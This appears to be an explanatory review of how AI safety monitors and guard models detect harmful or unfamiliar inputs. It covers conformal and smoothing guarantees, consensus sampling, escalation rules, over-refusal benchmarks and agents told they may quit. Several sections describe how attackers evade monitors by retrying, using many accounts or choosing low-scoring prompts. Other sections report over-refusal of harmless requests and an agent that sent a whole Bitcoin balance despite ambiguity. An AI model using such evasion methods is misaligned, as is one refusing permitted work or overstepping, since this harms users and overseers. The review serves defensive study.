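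### Assumptions a deployed language model could meet

Developers could already use the guarantees that cover changes they make themselves. They know when they alter the temperature or precision, and can then recalibrate. When they release a new version, they can compare its probabilities with the old version's. The main uncertainty is whether the prompts have changed. A sample of unlabelled traffic can reveal large changes, but not rare new kinds of request.

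PQ learning comes closest to a guarantee for blind spots, but its two main assumptions are hard to meet together. A class as rich as a neural network may well contain the correct rule for when to refuse, but the theorem then requires more labelled data than anyone could collect. A developer could instead use a much smaller class, such as weighted sums of 20 features taken from the model's activations, which has a VC dimension of 21. About a million labelled conversations, roughly twelve times the size of the training set in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, would then limit errors to 10% of new inputs and abstentions to 5% of old ones. But if the 20 features don't distinguish secure from insecure code, the class doesn't contain the correct rule and the guarantee doesn't apply.

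Methods that rely on feedback or a mentor suit tasks in which errors show up quickly and can be reversed, such as sorting messages or drafting code that someone will test. They are a poor fit for requests whose harm happens outside the conversation. For those requests, a developer could have experts review a random sample of answers and use their judgments as feedback, but the bound would then tighten only as experts review more answers. After 30,000 reviews, it would still allow an excess of several percentage points, which is far too loose for harms that should almost never happen.

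## Can an attacker make a harmful input look familiar?

Some unfamiliar inputs, such as a request in Swahili or a new kind of tool error, reach a monitor by accident. An adaptive attacker knows how the monitor works and searches for a wording that keeps the harmful request but gets an ordinary score. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect unintentionally, when a policy finds answers that its reward model overrates.

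### Chosen inputs and repeated attempts

A monitor's recall is an average over a test set. If a monitor flags 95 of 100 harmful prompts and such prompts arrive at random, about one in twenty gets through. An attacker who learns which five the monitor misses can send only those and get through every time. The conformal limit on missed harm also fails against this attacker, because an input picked for its low score is not exchangeable with the calibration examples. PQ learning's guarantee covers inputs that an adversary chooses, but only when they arrive as a batch.

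An attacker who doesn't know which prompts get through can simply keep trying. If each attempt passes with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one of n attempts passes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to four levels of recall. The first is the best average recall in Feng and colleagues' benchmark.

| Recall | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
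|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.7% | 54% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | >99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next, and this is rarely quite true. A monitor with no randomness gives the same result every time it receives the same prompt. If it misses every prompt on 5% of topics and catches every prompt on the rest, an attacker with one fixed goal has a 5% chance of success however often they try. But an attacker who can tell which attempts came close will improve with practice, and the formula then understates the risk. Attackers also share prompts that work, so once one has passed, everyone who copies it is likely to succeed until the developer fixes the problem.

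### A robust detector would give a robust classifier

Most of the theory on this subject comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels slightly, which produces what researchers call an adversarial example. Classifiers that resist such changes have proved hard to build, so many researchers have tried to detect the altered images instead. Detection seems easier because a detector doesn't have to work out what the original image showed.

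Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it is not much easier. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε for a given image if it labels the original correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of it. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

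1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

Suppose images are points on a line, the original is at 0, and the detector is robust at distance 2. An attacker moves the image to 1, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches between 0 and 2 for an input the detector accepts. It will find one, because the detector accepts the original at 0. Any accepted input in that range is within 2 of the original, so its label is right. The same argument works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, because two steps of ε/2 then never lead farther than ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

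Conversely, a developer can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 would take far too long. But the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a lack of data seems to be what limits robust classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, developers can already train a classifier to label every altered training image correctly, yet it does much worse on altered images it hasn't seen. Nobody knows how to close that gap by using more computation when the classifier runs. A highly robust detector would therefore be a breakthrough in classification as well.

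Tramèr checked the claims for 14 published detectors in this way. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector supposedly gave 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 2.9 units, while the best classifier known reached 30% on changes half that size. Another supposedly worked against changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could turn a 3 into an 8. Such claims arose mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, which took no account of the detector. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences.

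The figures for classifiers and detectors agree much better when researchers prove robustness instead of measuring it. One certified classifier keeps 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a given distance, and a certified detector keeps 37% at twice that distance. When both distances are doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%.

This is a reason to distrust any simple statistical test that is supposed to catch every attack, but it doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. People have no trouble recognizing slightly altered pictures, so robust classification must be possible.

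A guard model combined with an OOD detector has the same structure, since flagging an input as unusual counts as rejecting it. The number of changed words obeys the triangle inequality, so if the combination withstood every change of up to ten words, a slow guard model with no OOD detector could withstand every change of up to five. However, Tramèr counts rejecting any unaltered input as an error, while flagging an unaltered harmful prompt as unusual is not a mistake for a monitor, so the monitor's task is somewhat easier than the theorem assumes.

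### Widening the threshold

A developer who can't stop attackers from editing inputs may still be able to limit how much the edits help. In robust conformal prediction, the developer calculates the most a limited edit could change a score, then widens the threshold by that amount.

The monitor calibrated on 99 harmful prompts flags anything that scores at or above their fifth lowest score. If that score is 3.0 and no permitted edit can lower a score by more than 0.5, the threshold can be lowered to 2.5 to allow for edits. The monitor then still misses at most 5% of new harmful prompts, even if the attacker edits all of them, because a prompt that scored at least 3.0 before the edit scores at least 2.5 after it. But it also flags harmless prompts that score between 2.5 and 3.0.

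The hard part is establishing the 0.5, since a neural network's score can jump after a tiny edit. Randomized smoothing replaces the score with an average that can't jump. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, gives each copy a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. Two inputs that are close together produce nearly the same range of noisy copies, so their averages must be close too. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the edit moves the input by at most ε, then

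Φ⁻¹(average after the edit) ≤ Φ⁻¹(average before the edit) + ε/σ.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the edit can add at most 0.5 standard deviations. An average of 0.80 corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations, so no permitted edit can raise it above 1.34, which corresponds to an average of 0.91. The same limit applies to lowering the average. More noise makes the limit tighter but also blurs the input, so the score becomes less informative.

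Researchers have mostly tested this on image classifiers that return a set of labels, calibrated to contain the right one 90% of the time. The attacker tries to make the classifier leave the right label out of the set. A wider threshold lets more labels in, but a set of every possible label would always contain the right one and give no information. A method is therefore useful only if its sets stay small.

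### A gap in the first proof

Gendler, Weng and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. Their proof applied to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can calculate for a neural network. They estimated it from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and the proof did not account for the error in that estimate.

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), two of whom co-wrote the original paper, identify the gap in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* and explain why the obvious repair fails. The threshold depends on every calibration example, so all the estimates have to be good at once. With 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence in each estimate, the confidence that all are good is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%.

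Their own repair uses the estimate itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores, as long as the system computes them in the same way for old and new inputs. The developer then needs a margin for sampling error only on the new input:

margin = √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the chance that the margin is too small. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, the margin is 0.116, and the method has to apply it twice, once for the original input and once for the edited one. That is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 0.9, adding 0.116 already takes it past the highest possible score, and every label gets in.

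In their experiments, the repaired method did return every label: all 10 on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores so that fewer lay close to the threshold and widening it added fewer labels. Together with further changes to the training or the margin, this cut the average set to 2.3, 18.3 and 59.1 labels, respectively.

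Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, use existing verification programs instead of noise. These programs calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output over all inputs within a given distance. This makes the proof only a few lines long, but the programs require access to the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, their main comparison allowed edits of only 0.02, less than a sixth of the size Yan's team allowed.

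### One noisy copy instead of 10,000

Sampling error was still the main problem. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced it by recording only whether each noisy copy's score passes a cutoff. The system then only has to estimate the share of copies that pass, for which tight statistical bounds exist. About 150 copies per CIFAR-10 picture were enough, compared with around 10,000 for earlier methods. The limit on the attacker's influence also depends only on that share, so the system can calculate this limit once instead of separately for every calibration example. On ImageNet, the best previous method returned every label at the 90% target, even with 2,000 copies per picture.

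*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes a method that needs only one noisy copy of each input. The method limits how far an edit can lower the guarantee, instead of how far it can change each score. With σ = 0.5, an edit of size 0.25 can lower a 96.3% guarantee to 90% at worst, so a developer who wants 90% under attack can calibrate for 96.3% and run the model once per input. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the method guarantees 90% under attack.

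| Largest edit | Guarantee needed without an attack | Average number of labels, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 |

The failure in the last row probably happened because the calibration set was too small. By the rank argument, a 99.7% guarantee requires about 370 examples, and the experiment used roughly 205. More examples would help, but the sets were already growing quickly. The edits are also very small. An edit of 0.75, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 1.4% of its range.

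With a big model, processing 5,000 ImageNet pictures took under three minutes, compared with nearly six hours for a method that needed 128 noisy copies to get comparable sets. However, the guarantee is an average over the random noise, so the system must draw the noise after the attacker has settled on an input. If the noise is fixed in advance, an attacker can search for an edit that defeats it.

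### Rewording a text is not a small edit

Two pictures that differ by a tiny amount in every pixel look the same to a person, so it makes sense to require a model to give both the same label. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has found a workable way to define a similar neighbourhood of texts that share a meaning. Changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and a paraphrase, translation or cipher can replace every word and still ask for the same thing.

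A developer could still limit how many words the attacker may change. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method works on data made of zeros and ones, and limits how many entries the attacker can switch on or off. Their tests allowed at most one entry to be switched on and three to be switched off. A similar method for text might handle a few swapped words. But to cover every paraphrase of a 20-word request, the limit would have to allow 20 replacements, which are enough to turn any 20-word text into any other, including a harmful request into a harmless one. To account for that many changes, the threshold would have to move so far that the monitor flagged everything.

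Distance between embeddings looks more promising, because ordinary texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. But a guarantee would need a proof that no paraphrase can move the embedding far, even one written to do so, and randomized smoothing doesn't provide that proof.

### Drawing a box around harmful activations

Kezins and colleagues moved the problem from the text to the activations just before a guard model's final score. At that point the rest of the calculation is simple. The model multiplies the activations x by weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

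score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

They recorded the activations for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, the model is certain to flag any text whose activations fall inside. The lowest score is always at one corner, so only that corner needs to be checked. It lies at the lower edge of the box in each dimension where the weight is positive and at the upper edge where the weight is negative.

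Suppose a model uses two activations, with weights 1 and −1 and no constant, and two toxic texts sit at (1, 0) and (3, 2). Both score 0.73. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, and its lowest score is 0.27, at the corner (1, 2). With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails even though the model flags both texts. The researchers rotated their boxes to fit the data more closely, which would fix this example. But in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, even a rotated box contains a lot of space that real texts may never occupy.

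They tested three guard models they had trained themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Every box failed for all three. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any threshold in use. Any box that contains a text the model misses is bound to fail, so empty corners were not the only cause. In such cases the developers could have found the problem without verification, by running the model on the same 10,000 texts.

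A second method replaces the box with a fitted probability distribution and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless test texts, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lower thresholds raised the share to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts and GPT-2 flagged 83. These shares are again averages over random draws from the fitted distribution, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

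Both methods check only the last step of the model. They don't limit which activations an attacker can produce with a cleverly written text. Kezins and colleagues also note that a kind of harm missing from the 10,000 texts gets no certificate.

### When the unsafe models cooperate

Consensus sampling assumes that at least s of k models are safe, but it doesn't assume that an attacker's edits are small. Its limit on harmful answers holds even if an attacker controls the other models, though the attacker can still make it less useful. The algorithm compares the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give an answer with the average of all k. If the unsafe models give almost no probability to the answers that the safe models favour, they lower the first average more than the second, and the algorithm rejects those answers more often. The effect is stronger when the safe majority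 is smaller. If the safe models all give an answer the same probability and the others give it none, the algorithm accepts it 75% of the time when two of three models are safe, but only about 4% of the time when 51 of 101 are.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) measures this effect in a simulation that sets s to the smallest possible majority. It also proposes an alternative called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If no answer passes within the allowed number of rounds, this method takes the rejected answers that came closest to passing and returns the one with the most support from the models that favour it most. In the table, the share from unsafe models is what remains after the other two shares.

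| Method | Unsafe models | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | Not colluding | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Consensus sampling | Colluding | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Not colluding | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Colluding | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new method is far better by the paper's standard, which counts abstention as a failure. The fourth column matters more to an operator who would rather give no answer than a harmful one, and there the new method roughly doubles the share of answers from unsafe models. But only about one in twelve of the answers that consensus sampling gave under collusion came from a safe model. The simulation records where an answer came from, not whether it was harmful, so these results don't contradict the original theorem.

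That theorem also applies to one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that with R rounds, a single response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 2.3 bits with four rounds. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so the limit does not rule out leaking the whole number over 23 responses. They expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

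### What defenders can do

Randomization is one of the few defences that researchers have tested against attackers who knew about it. Zargarbashi and colleagues used an attack designed to account for the noise in smoothed models. The smoothed models' label sets lost the right label much more slowly than an ordinary classifier's. In related experiments by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, very small edits removed the right label from nearly all of an ordinary classifier's sets. Tramèr warns that randomized defences can be notoriously hard to evaluate when no proof supports them.

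Noise also helps a persistent attacker. If the system draws new noise each time, each resend of the same prompt gets another chance to pass. A prompt that passes 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing at least once in 22 tries. Reusing the noise for identical prompts removes the benefit of exact resends, but the attacker can still get a new draw by changing a comma.

When a system combines several dissimilar signals, a harmful input has to get past all of them. Two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful prompts will together miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same prompts. In either case, their combined false alarm rate can be nearly the sum of their separate rates. Even if the misses are independent on a test set, an attacker will look for inputs that both monitors miss. He, Wei and colleagues tested combined defences for image classifiers against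 attackers who had adapted to them, and concluded in 2017 that several weak defences do not make a strong one. Adding OOD detectors did help in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, but nobody had adapted the failures they caught to evade the detectors.

People who knew about guard models have also tried to get past them. In 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported on thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to break a defence, against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Kezins and colleagues accept that these guard models resist attack well in practice, but object that red-teaming can only rule out attacks that someone has tried.

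There is less evidence that secrecy, limits on attempts and retraining on flagged cases work. None of the studies described here tests any of these defenses against attackers who knew about it.

A developer can keep the signals and thresholds secret, but attackers still learn something each time the system blocks or answers a request. Ten such results can, in principle, distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so secrecy should work better when the developer limits the number of attempts.

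Account limits can stop most attackers who have one account, but not those who have many. Suppose a service suspends any account that gets three flags in 20 messages. With a false positive rate of 1%, only about one harmless run of 20 messages in 1,000 would trigger a suspension. An attacker whose attempts each have a 5% chance of passing would succeed before the third flag only 14% of the time, compared with 64% over 20 attempts with no limit. With 20 accounts, the same attacker would get 60 attempts and succeed 95% of the time. The estimate for harmless users also holds only if false alarms are spread randomly among them. If the detector's training data included no Swahili, this rule could suspend almost every Swahili speaker within a few messages.

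Retraining on flagged cases, as AdaptiveGuard does, can shorten the time a successful attack stays useful. But the flagged cases are mostly attacks that failed, and the ones that got through are missing from the new training data unless someone discovers them another way. An attacker who knows about the retraining can also influence it by choosing what to send. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* includes a related step for when someone later judges an answer unsafe. The system stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability for similar prompts. In simulation, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. The method assumes that a model's reported probabilities can't be falsified later.

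## What should a model do when it is unsure?

Detecting an unfamiliar input helps only if the system then responds well. The usual starting point is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between a recognition system's errors and the cases it declines. Under this rule, a system escalates when the expected loss from acting is greater than the loss from escalating.

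### The price of a review

If harm costs L, a review costs c, and the chance of harm is p, acting costs pL on average. The system should therefore escalate when

p > c / L.

If harm is 100 times as bad as the burden of a review, a review is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. At a 3% chance, the expected harm from acting is three times the burden of a review. At 0.2%, it is only a fifth of that burden, so acting without a review is better.

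This assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) adds the reviewer's errors to the penalty for escalating. If the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, the penalty is 1 + 2 = 3, and the threshold rises to 3%.

Suppose that refusing a harmless request also causes a loss of 5, while refusing a harmful one causes none. Acting then has the lowest expected loss when the chance of harm is below 1%, review by a perfect reviewer has the lowest from 1% to 80%, and refusal has the lowest above 80%. Without a reviewer, the system should refuse when the chance of harm is above 4.8%.

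A miscalibrated model applies the rule at the wrong threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) write the threshold as a probability of being right, here 99%, and show that a constant bias in the model's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. A model that is overconfident by three percentage points will act until the true chance of harm reaches 4%, where the average loss is 4 per action. A model that is underconfident by three points never reports confidence above 97%, so it escalates everything. Most of the chat models in the multiple-choice experiments were far too overconfident for a 99% threshold.

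Escalating even a small share of requests to people takes a lot of labour. A service that escalates 2% of a million daily requests sends reviewers 20,000 cases a day. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. At five minutes each, it takes about 208 people.

The escalated cases also have to be worth reviewing. If the harm from a missed case costs 100 times as much as a review, reviewing flags is worthwhile only when more than one in 100 is a true case. When one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the best monitor in Feng and colleagues' benchmark would produce about one true case in 220 flags. Reviewing them all would be worthwhile only if the harm cost at least 220 times as much as a review.

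An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs, because that depends on whether its wrong answers are the ones sent for review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a rule determined which audits went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify for a 76% reliability target, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

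### Six ways to be cautious

A model can refuse immediately and without involving anyone else, but refusing can do harm, so it is the right default only when a wrong answer would be worse than none. For example, a monitor may well flag a message as unusual because it is in a rare language, when the sender needs to know what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach.

Asking the user works well when the uncertainty is about what the user wants. If an agent has to send money and finds two saved addresses, the user can quickly say which one is right. Asking works badly when the user may be the source of the danger, because the person asking in cipher about a burglar alarm can reply that the alarm is theirs. It also doesn't help if the agent is running overnight and the user is asleep.

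An unsure model can refer the input to a stronger model, which is available at any hour and costs less than a person. Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge during training improved accuracy overall, but hardly at all on safety questions. The danger in live use is that both models have the same gap in their safety training, as they might with requests written in cipher.

A person can settle questions that the training data leave open, such as the one about the vase. But people are slow and get tired, and a reviewer who sees one tool call out of context may have less information about it than the agent has.

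Pausing gives time for any of these, provided the situation does not change in the meantime. An agent that stops after deleting the old copy of a database but before writing the new one does more damage than one that finishes or never starts. The best time to stop is before the first step that cannot be undone, so a monitor that checks an agent's plan at the start is more useful than an equally accurate one that triggers halfway through.

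An agent can also take a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending it, or moving files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them. This keeps the task moving while a person reviews it. Which default is safe depends on the system. Doing nothing is safe for a chatbot, for example, but not for a robot holding a pan of hot oil. Somebody also has to choose the default in advance, so it may not be safe in a situation that nobody foresaw.

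### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal means blocking harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Typical cases are a nurse asking about lethal doses and a novelist asking about poisons. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial filters, open guard models and prompted language models on harmless look-alikes and real attacks. Some of the results are below. The jailbreaks had already worked against leading models, and the delay is the average on harmless prompts.

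| Guardrail | F1, harmless look-alikes | F1, jailbreaks | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.98 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written reasoning | 0.86 | 0.99 | 7.9 |

F1 scores are hard to convert into penalties, but if every prompt in a set has the same correct label, a score of F means that the guardrail classified F/(2 − F) of them correctly. By this formula, Azure let every look-alike through and caught about 4% of the jailbreaks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of the jailbreaks and blocked about 23% of the look-alikes. With the penalties used above, where a wrong refusal counts as 5, blocking 23% of the look-alikes gives an average penalty of more than one unit per look-alike, which is higher than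 the penalty for having a person read every one.

Bedrock's apparent success at avoiding the trade-off does not extend to another test set, a popular collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts. Its F1 score there was 0.11, which would mean that it blocked about 94% of them. This may be because many of these prompts tell the chatbot to act as some character or machine, as many jailbreaks do.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that no guardrail can be best at safety, usefulness and speed together. Their data fit this loosely. Enkrypt AI, where they work, made the product that came closest to doing well on all three, so I would want to see that result repeated elsewhere. The models they tested are also old now. The comparison still shows why a filter's catch rate should never be reported without its effects on usefulness and speed.

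### Telling agents that they may quit

An agent that can't finish a task safely could stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this when told they can, in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, including bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user's request is always well meant but leaves out something important, and the simulator makes trouble more likely.

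Twelve models attempted the tasks under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention quitting. The second set told the agent it could quit whenever it wanted. The third told it it must quit if it could not rule out bad consequences for any of its possible actions, or if it lacked the information to act safely. A researcher who had not seen the benchmark wrote the third set. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

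Allowing models to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. In one run, the agent found two Bitcoin addresses in the user's notes, observed that this was ambiguous, and sent the entire balance to the first one anyway. Instructing models to quit under stated conditions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares five of the models at baseline and with that instruction.

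| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The small average loss of helpfulness came from the six proprietary models, which lost about 0.10 in helpfulness while gaining 0.64 in safety. The six open models gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, though most of them rarely quit.

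Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks and was almost as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues explain that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. That is plausible, but the benchmark contains only tasks designed to go wrong, so it doesn't measure how much helpfulness agents lose by quitting safe tasks. Quitting also automatically improves the safety score, and an agent that quit every task at once would get a perfect 3. Taken literally, an instruction to quit unless bad consequences can be ruled out puts Chow's threshold close to zero, so the agent should quit at almost any risk. That may be right for an agent that moves money, but it would make an agent that sorts holiday photographs useless. The quit rates are also weak evidence of how often agents would stop to ask in ordinary work.

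Still, adding a paragraph to an agent's instructions takes almost no effort, and it helped the better models a lot. The experiment also shows that the models could often recognize a risky situation but went ahead because nobody had told them to stop.

### How sure is sure enough?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when eight models escalate a decision to a person if they are given no threshold for doing so. The tasks came from records of human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. For each case, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time.

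For GPT-5-mini that level was 53%, which under Chow's rule means it behaves as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation. For GPT-5-nano it was 91%, which implies a ratio of eleven. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Without the accuracy statement, the models had to judge their own accuracy, and they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

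The researchers then told two models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the correct confidence threshold 75%. The figures are the shares of decisions that followed the correct rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

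Fine-tuning worked better still. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked examples that show how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost and compare it with the cost of escalating. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in the training examples.

However, the model had learned to do the arithmetic, not to judge its own reliability. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. An input outside training coverage comes without an accuracy statement, so a model trained this way would apply the right rule to a made-up figure.

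A separate test used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Six models escalated between 68% and 100% of these, whether or not they received the accuracy statement. They evidently leave some decisions to people however accurate the prediction is. This is encouraging for cases like the vase, as long as the model detects them.

### Handing over partway through an answer

Most systems that pair a small model with a large one choose between them before the small one starts or after it finishes. Shaikh tested whether the small model could hand over partway through an answer. As the small model writes, the system uses the token probabilities to keep a running estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. When the estimate drops below a threshold, the large model takes over.

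The test used 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 62.3% of them and a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 80.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the system handed 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. It generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model alone, because it abandoned bad answers early. A system that waited until each answer was complete reached about the same accuracy but used 41% more tokens than the small model alone. Token counts understate the compute both systems used relative to the small model, since each token from the large model takes several times as much compute.

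The large model also failed in 43 (44%) of the 97 cases where the small model failed, so escalating those cases to it could not have helped. Both models came from the same family, and models that share a developer's safety data may also share its gaps and so fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

In a simulation, some wrong answers produced the same signals as right ones. As the share of failures that did this rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An operator who monitored only the escalation rate would have thought things were improving. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and escalating have the same expected loss, using a wrong estimate adds at most L, the loss from harm, times the estimate's average error. If harm counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as 1, and the estimates are off by two percentage points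 on average, the added loss is at most 2 per decision, or twice the loss from a review.

### Does predicting failure prevent it?

Chow's rule assumes that escalating helps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that it may not. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail its task, based on the agent's steps so far. The critic did this very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

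On a set of questions that require combining several documents, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and at most 38.5% of the time with it. Another agent, GLM-4.7, was almost unaffected. The interventions rescued some tasks but derailed others that were going well. If p is the share of tasks the agent would fail, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of the rest that it ruins, then

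change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued 12% of its failures and ruined 56% of its successes, for a net gain of 4.5 percentage points in its success rate. With the same rescue and ruin rates, an agent that failed only half the time would lose 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before turning on an intervention system. They also calculate that even perfect prediction would have added only four to eight points.

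Their formula gives equal weight to a failure and a ruined success. If a failure did 100 times as much harm as a ruined task, the intervention in the pilot would be worthwhile whenever the agent failed more than about 4.5% of the time. An intervention that ruins some successful tasks may therefore still be justified for safety, but the developer has to know how often it prevents a failure.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked what a monitor should predict. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, quitting is worth 0, and handing a task to an expert subtracts 0.05. An agent has an 80% chance of failing at each of two tasks, so continuing is worth −0.6 in both. In the first task, the expert would succeed 90% of the time, so a handover is worth 0.75 and the agent should hand over. In the second, the agent has already broken something essential and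 the expert would succeed only 5% of the time, so a handover is worth −0.95 and the agent should quit. A monitor that predicts failure gives both tasks the same score, so its score can't determine whether the agent should hand over or quit.

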